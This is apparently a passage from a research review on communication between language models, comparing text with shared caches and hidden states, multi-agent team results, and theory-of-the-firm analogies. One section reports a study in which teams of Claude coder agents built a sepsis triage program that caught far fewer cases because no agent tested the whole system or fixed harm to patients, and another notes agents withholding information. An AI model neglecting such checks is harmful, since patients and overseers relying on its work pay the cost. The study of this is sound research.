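Caches did best on the first three tests. Chen and colleagues had trained the adapter on the same kinds of problems, but they didn't train the models that exchanged text. Results on the other three tests were mixed. Text beat caches for all six pairs of Qwen3 models on MMLU-Redux and for five of the six on MedQA, while caches beat text for all six on OpenBookQA.

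The choice of sender also mattered surprisingly little. Caches from Qwen3-14B gave lower scores than caches from the smaller Qwen3-8B on all six tests. Text from Mistral lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K by 10 points, but Mistral's cache raised it by 8. If the gain came from the sender's knowledge, a stronger sender should have produced a larger gain, so much of the gain probably comes from the adapter's training.

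Sending caches instead of text saved compute. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, text messages required about 34 trillion operations per question and caches about 8 trillion, mainly because the sender didn't have to generate roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning. These estimates leave out the adapter's operations and the data transfer. A cache message took up 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text.

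#### Sending a drafted answer

In *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the sender drafts an answer to the question before it communicates. A trained interface with 1.05 million parameters then converts the keys and values from the draft into a separate memory that the receiver can attend to. In the comparison condition, the receiver gets the same draft as text instead.

When both models saw the question, Draft-KV beat text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tests, by 5.9 points on average. In one cross-family pair, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, its results ranged from 0.3 points below text to 6.8 points above.

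Wu and colleagues infer that the draft's internal states preserve information that its text doesn't fully retain. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that small models read text poorly. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, Draft-KV's average lead over text was 8.1 points when the receiver was Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 2.1 when it was Qwen3-4B. On MMLU-Redux, the answers in the 8B model's drafts were right 75.0% of the time, but the 0.5B model scored 72.1% after reading them, less than if it had copied the answers. Wu and colleagues trained the Draft-KV interface to turn drafts into correct answers but didn't train the receiver to read drafts as text.

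### Agents with different documents

Latent communication should matter more when the sender has evidence that the receiver lacks. Three of the studies tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. Rossi and colleagues gave each of two agents one of the needed paragraphs and four irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues gave two senders one needed document each, and the senders processed these before anyone had asked the question. Wu and colleagues divided the relevant evidence at random between a sender and a receiver. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording.

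| Study | Sender and receiver | Receiver with its share | One model with all documents | Text | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B to a copy | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20.5 | 25.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Two Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | | 35.9 | 23.8 | 56.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.3 | | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.3 | | 28.2 | 28.5 |
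| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.3 | | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 42.7 | | 41.7 | 45.1 |

Internal states beat text in every row, but the rows don't all support the same conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the text message consisted of the senders' complete documents, word for word, so missing information can't explain why text scored 32 points lower than internal states. The single model had the same documents in a different arrangement and scored 12 points higher than the team that used text, which shows how sensitive this receiver is to presentation.

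Training is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues trained their adapter on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples, and Rossi and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000. Such training can teach a receiver to give short answers in the expected form, which score higher on this measure. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this adaptation from that of the information transferred. Their clearest gain was in speed, with the receiver beginning to answer after 48 milliseconds instead of 410.

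Wu and colleagues kept HotpotQA out of the last stage of training, which used test questions, so their results are better evidence that information passed from sender to receiver. The results are also less favourable, because with the two weaker senders the receiver did better with no message than with either kind.

### Sending the wrong message

Because a trained or altered receiver may improve for reasons unrelated to the message, Zhang and Emu propose a further check. They run the system as usual, then replace the sender's message with one it produced for a different question of about the same length. The receiver's own question and instructions stay the same. The gain from having a message then splits into two parts:

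right message − no message = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message)

The first bracket is the gain that remains when the message is about a different question, and the second is the gain from the right content. Zhang and Emu applied this check to LatentMAS with 40 latent steps and averaged the scores for four wrong messages per question. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

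| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Remains with the wrong message | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

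Qwen3-4B's 15-point gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, means nine more correct answers out of 60. Messages about unrelated problems produced a gain of five answers, and the right content accounted for the other four. Zhang and Emu don't establish why an unrelated message would help. Any message might change how long the receiver reasons, which could matter because each answer was limited to 2,048 tokens.

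These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.4 to 12.5, and the researchers ran each MATH-500 test only once. On GSM8K, they ran the smaller model three times. Its total effect was near zero because the harm from receiving any message at all slightly outweighed the benefit of the message's content, and both effects were statistically significant.

The right content doesn't necessarily have to come from another agent. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate its own message with the same amount of compute. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message scored 2.0 points lower than the self-generated one, a difference that could be due to chance. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message scored 10 points higher. But in that test, the self-generated message also scored about eight points lower than a message about the wrong problem. This is hard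 to explain and is a reason not to rely on one run of 40 questions.

#### When content makes no difference

Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of check on Cache-to-Cache, using its developers' released version. On ARC-Challenge, the method raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.4 points, of which 0.4 came from the right message. On MMLU-Redux, it raised accuracy by 12.3 points, and the wrong message did slightly better than the right one. LatentMAS raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 4.9 points, of which 0.6 came from the right content.

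The fuser itself therefore supplied almost all of Cache-to-Cache's gain. When Wu and colleagues enlarged the sender from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the sender's accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 30 points, but the receiver's rose by only 3.5. They also trained four fusers themselves and found that the effect of sending the right content was no larger than chance could explain in 13 of 20 tests, and no more than a few points in the other seven.

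In these tests the receiver already had the question, and a Cache-to-Cache message contains only the sender's processing of that question. A receiver that has the question may need little of such a message. Chen and colleagues sent caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and set most of the contents to zero. When the receiver could see the question, keeping 10 of the cache's 288 parts gave 88.3% on GSM8K, close to the 91.7% with all of them, and 10 parts chosen at random worked just as well. When the receiver couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

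#### When content matters

The content of a message makes a large difference when it includes something the receiver doesn't have. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, Draft-KV scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux with the right message, 36.4% with the wrong one and 37.5% with none. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, the right content added 45.9 points on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.2 when Wu and colleagues sent the states from the question instead of those from the drafted answer. The useful part of the message was the sender's drafted answer, which a text message would normally contain too.

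Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found a similar dependence on content in diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right, so two agents can exchange messages while both answers are unfinished. The researchers trained an adapter that compresses one agent's state into four vectors of 128 numbers and passes them to the other.

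Gazzaev and colleagues used science questions from the QASC test, each of which depends on two facts, and gave one fact to each agent. The receiver scored 80.8% with the right messages, 72.6% with none and 46.8% with messages about another question. They emphasise the 34-point difference between right and wrong messages. Most of that difference is harm from the wrong messages, since the right ones added 8.2 points over no message.

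Timing also had a large effect. In the runs above, the agents exchanged messages four times. A single exchange just before the final answer raised the score to 87.8%, probably because each agent could finish processing its own fact first. But on a table-lookup task like Chu and Shen's, one late exchange scored 10.8%, about the same as guessing among ten entries, while two exchanges, a request and a reply, scored 100%.

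The study shows that vectors can convey specific facts, but it doesn't compare them with text. A short sentence could also state one scientific fact or the number of a table entry. Each adapter is also specific to its task, and the researchers detected no benefit from reusing one on a different task without retraining.

### Why a model can't simply use another's states

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied what happens when a receiver has to use states it didn't compute. The sender and receiver, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, processed the same passage, but the answer to a question was blanked out of the receiver's copy. The receiver answered 18% of 200 questions correctly without help and 66.5% with the full passage.

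The researchers first replaced the receiver's keys with similar ones. To give replacement the best chance, they took the closest match to each correct key from 6,000 keys that the same model had produced for other texts. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the correct keys, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The receiver then answered none of the questions, which is worse than its score without help, so the substitutes had also stopped it from using the text it already had.

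Deng and colleagues attribute this to the way attention uses keys. Most of the weight goes to the tokens with the highest scores, so a small change in the scores can redirect it. Suppose two tokens have scores of 6 and 4. The first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. If new keys change the scores to 4.5 and 5.5, the first gets only 27%. A cosine similarity of 0.826 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees between the old key and the new one, which is large enough to allow such reversals. The researchers estimate that keys stop working below a similarity of about 0.995, or an angle of 6 degrees.

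Adding the sender's cache beside the receiver's own, so that the receiver could attend to either, worked much better. The receiver answered 55.5% of the questions correctly with no training. Training small adapters on its queries, keys and values raised this to 69.5%, and the difference from its score with the full passage could be due to chance. When the sender had processed the passage with the answer blanked out, the scores were 18.5% without the adapters and 20.0% with them, so the content of the cache mattered. Sending the passage as text would have worked about as well, since the receiver is a copy of the same model.

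Passing hidden states gave the opposite result. A layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a moderate error carries through without redirecting attention as abruptly. Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's hidden states at the blank with the sender's, halfway through the layers. The receiver then answered 56.7% of 120 questions correctly, compared with 20% without help and 74.2% with the full passage.

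Adding hidden states to the receiver's own was less effective than replacing them. Among the questions the receiver could answer from the full passage, it answered 43.8% correctly with addition and 74.2% with replacement. The comparison isn't quite even, because the added states were a mixture from three senders. Replacement also had help that a working system wouldn't have, because the researchers specified where the answer belonged and tried several layers.

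These results contradict Liu's survey of latent communication, which classifies 18 methods by what they send and how the receiver combines it with its own state, and concludes that designers can make these two choices largely independently. Deng and colleagues argue that a received cache should be added to the receiver's own, while a received hidden state should replace the receiver's. LatentMAS and Draft-KV follow the rule for caches, because both leave the receiver's own cache intact. But the evidence for the rule comes mostly from one small model and one run of each experiment.

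Neither approach worked between model families. When Deng and colleagues added a cache from GPT-Neo-1.3B, converted by a fixed projection, the receiver answered 1% of the questions. Training the receiver's adapters raised this to 8% at most, while a cache that didn't contain the answer gave 8.5%. Chen and colleagues succeeded with Mistral and Qwen by replacing the fixed projection with an adapter trained for 30,000 steps to reproduce Qwen's own caches.

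Only a narrow range of senders works without such a translation. Deng and colleagues trained an adapter on the receiver's own caches and tested it on caches from other senders. It worked when the sender's cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's, but at 0.9933 the receiver did no better than with a cache that lacked the answer.

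## Agent teams on long tasks with tools

Most of the comparisons so far used questions that a model can answer from its prompt and weights. An agent that repairs software or researches a company has to gather information as it works, by opening files and running searches. Each tool call can give it evidence that no other agent has, so its messages can add information about the answer. The results also accumulate in its context, so an agent that has read forty web pages carries all of them into every later step, even if it needed only one line from each. If several agents divide the reading, four of them can read four annual reports in the time one agent takes to read one.

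*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compares single agents with teams on tasks of this kind. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team with up to four agents:

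- **Independent:** the agents have no contact, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among workers, checks what they send back and combines it, over several rounds.
- **Decentralised:** every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and the workers can also contact each other to a limited extent.

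The table shows how often the single agent succeeded and how much that rate changed, in relative terms, with three of the team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
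| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, a relative gain of 80.8%, and fell from 56.8% to 17.0% on planning, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

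Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to explain the two extremes. On Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, without much depth. In the centralised team, one worker covered the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

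The study's measure of task complexity gives the two benchmarks almost the same score, 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft. The difference between them is whether an agent can do one part of the task without waiting for another.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 configurations, to predict success from the model's general ability, the task and the design. Two of its terms suggest a point beyond which more agents do harm. With the variables in standard deviations from their means, these terms put the effect of extra agents at about

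0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's success rate on the task. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17 standard deviations above its mean, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The idea is plausible, since a single agent that rarely fails leaves a team little to improve, but the exact figure is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with a much higher or lower threshold. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that remains significant after this correction comes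 mainly from a different term, which shows only that systems of every design do better on tasks where single agents do well.

There are exceptions to the threshold. OpenAI's models solved 46.5% of the Finance Agent tasks working alone and 79% in centralised teams. The decentralised teams also outperformed single agents on Workbench, where single agents were well above the threshold. The journal version describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design rather than a universal principle.

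The regression has a modest cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The measurements of coordination, such as how many messages the agents sent and how much of their work overlapped, therefore added very little. They could hardly have added much, because the study gives each design a single value for each measurement and reuses it on every benchmark.

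The regression is better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 54% for a model that used only the agents' ability. But it had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it.

### Error amplification of 17.2 and 4.4

The study's figures for error amplification are also widely quoted: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. In a summary for Google's research site, Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result.

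Kim and colleagues define these numbers as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. The numbers can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent's average success rate was 46.6%, so even a team that always failed would have less than twice its failure rate. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.3.

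The order of the designs still makes sense, because an orchestrator or a peer can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while the independent design has no such check. But in the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

### Lost information or a divided budget

Kim and colleagues attribute their "coordination tax" both to messages that compress the shared context and to budgets that leave each agent too little to work with. The PlanCraft results suggest that the budget is the cause. Independent agents sent each other no messages and lost the most performance, while hybrid teams had the most contact and lost the least (39.1%). All the agents could see the state of the game, so they didn't depend on messages to know it.

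The study's error counts support the same conclusion. Context omission is an agent's failure to use a fact that the system has already established. The rate of this error was 8.3% for centralised teams and 11.2% for decentralised ones, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams. If messages between agents regularly lost such facts, centralised and decentralised teams, which depend on messages, should have made this error more often than single agents.

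It is unclear whether the single agent and the teams had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues write that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task and a hybrid team 44.3, so with equal totals the single agent would have had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110. However, the study's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. The study also reports an "overhead" of 58% to 515%, but those percentages match the increase in turns, so they don't show how many tokens the teams used.

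Even a team with more tokens in total can have too few steps per agent to finish a long task. The researchers capped the number of steps and gave each agent in a team a smaller allowance, so that the totals would match. Suppose a single agent may take 30 steps and each of three agents may take 10. The single agent can then finish a recipe that needs 15 consecutive steps, but no member of the team can finish it alone. The same division does little harm on Finance Agent, because no agent has to complete a long chain of steps.

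The data also give little support to the claim that teams fall further behind single agents as the number of tools grows. The claim rests on a regression term that multiplies a design's efficiency by the number of tools and has a negative coefficient. Since the single agent is the most efficient design, the term as printed implies that single agents lose ground to teams when there are more tools. Workbench, with 16 tools, was also one of the benchmarks on which teams lost least.

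Kim and colleagues didn't vary the messages while holding each agent's budget constant, or the reverse, so we can't estimate either part of the tax from their study. They describe the cost and delay of text as a limitation, and suggest that passing internal states might reduce both.

### Three kinds of team failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures by reading what the agents had written. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Misalignment includes an agent withholding information or ignoring what another agent has told it.

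Sorting failures this way shows that a richer channel would fix few of them. The PlanCraft team that assigned an agent to check a visible inventory divided the work badly, which is a failure of specification. An agent that ignores a message has already received the information. Of these failures, only withholding keeps information from reaching another agent, and text could often have carried it. In the hidden-profile tests, for example, agents didn't mention the decisive facts.

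Information can also get lost when it has to pass through an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* gives the example of a subagent that finds a flaw in a program's login system during a security review. The flaw affects the work of a second subagent, which is reviewing the program's architecture, but the second subagent will learn of it only if the orchestrator notices the connection and forwards the finding. According to the guide, important details often disappear after several such handoffs. Like the planner that didn't mention the billing program, the orchestrator has to judge what another agent will need.

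### Diffusion of responsibility

Weak checking can have a social cause. In human groups, people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of Claude models.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had it. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that stayed within the limit could treat only 14 patients and catch at most half of the cases. The agents had to decide how to trade one goal against the other.

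In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. The coders couldn't message each other. All nine agents used the same model and the same folder, and all could run the code.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Missing more cases also made the programs cheaper to use, so the teams had chosen a program with a different trade-off rather than one that was worse on both goals. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it comes from one decision-maker that sees the whole problem.

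To find the cause, they had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were less common in teams. They used a regression to measure how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, before and after accounting for them. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

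| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after accounting for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that read the records had access to the number of patients each program had missed. It had to quote evidence for every behaviour it noted, but this information could still have influenced which ones it found.

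The group chat, the closest thing here to a richer channel, let all nine agents discuss how their modules fitted together. It recovered about half of the gap, though the gain wasn't statistically significant. Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider safety. The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This changed who had the job of checking, and it closed the gap on average, although the results were uneven for two of the models. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, apparently made the coders more cautious in their own modules without leading them to test the whole system.

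Passing internal states might not have helped. The coders could already run the program and see which patients it missed, but they lacked a reason to treat those patients as part of their own task.

Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the safety gap on a second task, a program that recommends news articles and has to balance readership against misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents on safety, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task but the largest on the other, so a model's result on one task does not reliably predict how its teams will behave on another.

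### Separate contexts and parallel search

Dividing a long task also has benefits, which are clear in web research. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and return only their most important findings. The system deliberately discards the rest of what they read. If each of ten subagents reads 50,000 tokens and returns 1,000, the lead agent reads 10,000 tokens instead of 500,000.

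A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The comparison didn't hold compute equal. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic found that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team would have used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the company concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

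Kim and colleagues tried to match the budgets of centralised teams and a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, and the teams gained only 0.2%. This suggests that extra tokens caused much of Anthropic's gain, but it doesn't prove that they caused all of it, because the models and questions differ.

However, a single agent might not be able to use four times the tokens, because its context would fill up. It could periodically clear its context and continue from its own summary, but it would still have to do its searches one after another.

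A team may also be easiest to run when each subagent takes one request and returns one answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear input and output. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### A thousand agents and one proof

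The largest teams of 2026 worked on mathematics. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

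The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that organises the work in a shared graph:

1. An agent posts a theorem that the proof needs, written in Lean, with a description in ordinary language and links to the theorems it depends on.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.
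3. An agent looking for work asks the graph which unproved statements are ready.
4. Lean checks the finished proof, and from then on any agent can use the theorem.

With this arrangement, agents need to pass each other unusually little information. To use a theorem, an agent needs its exact statement and the definitions in it, but not the thousands of lines that prove it or the reasoning that led to them. The statement is nearly sufficient for any agent that builds on the theorem, and because Lean checks the proof, that agent doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

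A formal statement doesn't include everything that helps a team plan. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the project, describes a lemma that one agent had estimated would take a few days. Another agent read the proposed proof and saw that it depended on a theorem the project expected to take months. On another day, an agent found a mistake in a claim that another agent's whole approach relied on. The agents had to exchange this kind of information in ordinary language, and a second agent could correct it because it could read the plans.

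*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped. They shared their work through a Git repository, which stores versions of files, and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded what they had finished. Each agent had its own virtual machine because earlier tests had put about 100 agents on one shared machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out, a problem of large teams that has nothing to do with language.

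The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a seventh of the length. But the team also used a newer model and started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, so these reductions don't show that a larger team is more efficient.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, says a proof of this scale is too large and interconnected for any single agent. The group may be right, but Anthropic's account of the September project includes no run by a single agent with the same budget, and Zhang and colleagues compare the second team with the first. The projects therefore show that teams can do this work, but not whether dividing it has drawbacks.

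Someone might accept a considerable boundary cost to finish sooner. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do up to 28,700 hours of work, which would take one agent at the same speed about 3.3 years. Even if a single agent needed only half as many tokens, it would take more than a year and a half.

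## What a shared written language provides in return

Companies also have to decide whether to keep work in one group or divide it among several that must explain things to each other. In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) argue that firms share and transfer knowledge better than markets do. Their definition of knowledge covers both information, such as who knows what, and know-how, such as how to organise a research team. Much of it lies in how people have learned to work together, so a firm can't change its skills simply by hiring new workers.

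Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, instead treats knowledge as held by individuals and the firm as a way to combine what its specialists know. A pipeline that joins a speech recogniser to a language model resembles Grant's firm more than Kogut and Zander's. *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* criticises Kogut and Zander, among others, and argues that a theory of knowledge can't by itself explain why firms exist.

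### The cost of writing knowledge down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, write that readers of codified knowledge need a codebook, an agreed dictionary for interpreting what others have written. According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, a group without a codebook has to develop concepts, a language to describe them and then the codebook itself, all of which can be expensive. Once the codebook exists, writing down more knowledge costs much less, though the group has to keep the codebook consistent as it grows.

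David and Foray (2001), in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society*, accept that writing knowledge down almost certainly alters it and probably loses some of its meaning. A written recipe, for example, only partly replaces the grandmother who used to cook the dish. But copying the recipe costs almost nothing, and people can compare, classify and combine written recipes in ways they couldn't when each one existed only in somebody's memory.

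Language models learn natural language in training, so a designer who connects two of them doesn't have to teach them a shared codebook. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares language to a technical standard that each member of a community learns once and can then use with almost no effort per message. A large language model's training text is three to five orders of magnitude larger than the 30 to 400 million words a person has taken in by the age of 20, but the model only has to be trained once for all its copies.

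### Precise codes and common codes

A group can also develop a private language that suits its own work. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model when this is worthwhile. In the model, which a 2006 draft of the paper sets out in detail, a salesman meets clients and describes each client's problem to an engineer in one word. The two can learn only a few words, so some words cover several problems, and the engineer has to find out which one the client has. The average cost of doing so is

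D = Σ pₖ · d(nₖ)

where pₖ is how often the salesman uses word k, nₖ is the number of problems it covers, and d(n) is the cost of finding the right problem among n. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

Suppose a repair company has two services, each with its own salesman and engineer, and everyone can learn only two words. At service A, 80% of clients have a broken printer, 10% a broken screen and 10% a broken keyboard. At service B, 80% have a broken screen, 10% a broken printer and 10% a broken keyboard. The engineer has to check every kind of fault that a word covers.

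| Code | Checks per client at A | Checks per client at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each service has a word for its own most common fault | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both have a word for printers and another for everything else | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.55 |

The common code suits service A and makes service B much less efficient. In return, the salesmen can send clients to whichever engineer is free. If a client pays $100 and each check costs $40, the company earns $52 per client with separate codes and $38 with the common one. The common code is therefore more profitable only if cooperation lets the services handle at least 37% more clients. A common code is more attractive when vagueness does little harm, when cooperation brings large gains, or when the services see similar problems.

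The company could also hire a translator who knows both codes. Each service then keeps its own precise language and the two can still cooperate, but the company pays another salary. In the model, this is the best choice when vagueness costs the company a moderate amount and the salary isn't too high.

Incompatible codes can be disastrous. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Crémer and colleagues recount that the Air Force used "aircraft" to include helicopters and the Army did not, so the Army pilots didn't think a rule about aircraft in the no-fly zone applied to them.

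### Adapters for ten models

Ordinary text is like a common code that many AI components can use, while a learned adapter is like a private code between two models. The adapter can fit both models closely but is of little use to a third. If ten models all have to communicate in both directions through such adapters, each needs one for each of the nine others, or 90 adapters in total.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reduces the number of adapters needed by using a shared internal space. Each model gets one adapter that translates its cache into the space and one that translates out of it, so ten models need 20.

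| Channel | Adapters for ten models | New adapters for an eleventh | New adapters if one of the ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared internal space | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate adapter for each direction | 90 | 20 | 18 |

Dery and colleagues tested the shared space with two or three small models at a time, each with 100 to 400 million parameters. Each adapter was generally about a quarter the size of its model. At that size, 20 adapters would have about the same number of parameters as five models, and 90 adapters about the same number as 22 models. The adapter in *NinaXander* (2026), which connects two models from different families through a shared space, is much smaller, with 1.9% as many parameters as the two models combined.

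Models that communicate in text don't need a trained adapter, but each exchange takes longer. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), for example, systems that exchanged text took 5.1 to 8.8 times as long as those that exchanged translated caches. An adapter may therefore be worth training for two components that communicate constantly.

### Where the comparison with firms fails

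The salesman in the model can send only one word per client, so a common code has to be vague. But an agent can write as many sentences as it needs, and the strong models in Zeng's relay lost almost no facts in prose. For AI components, the drawback of a common language is mostly the compute needed to write and read longer messages.

Two copies of a model share all their weights, so a copy that receives a full transcript can rebuild the sender's state from it. Employees of the same firm share only some training and habits, and none can do this from a colleague's notes. Theories about firms therefore probably overstate how much information is lost between copies. They fit models from different makers better, since those models share a written language but not their weights.

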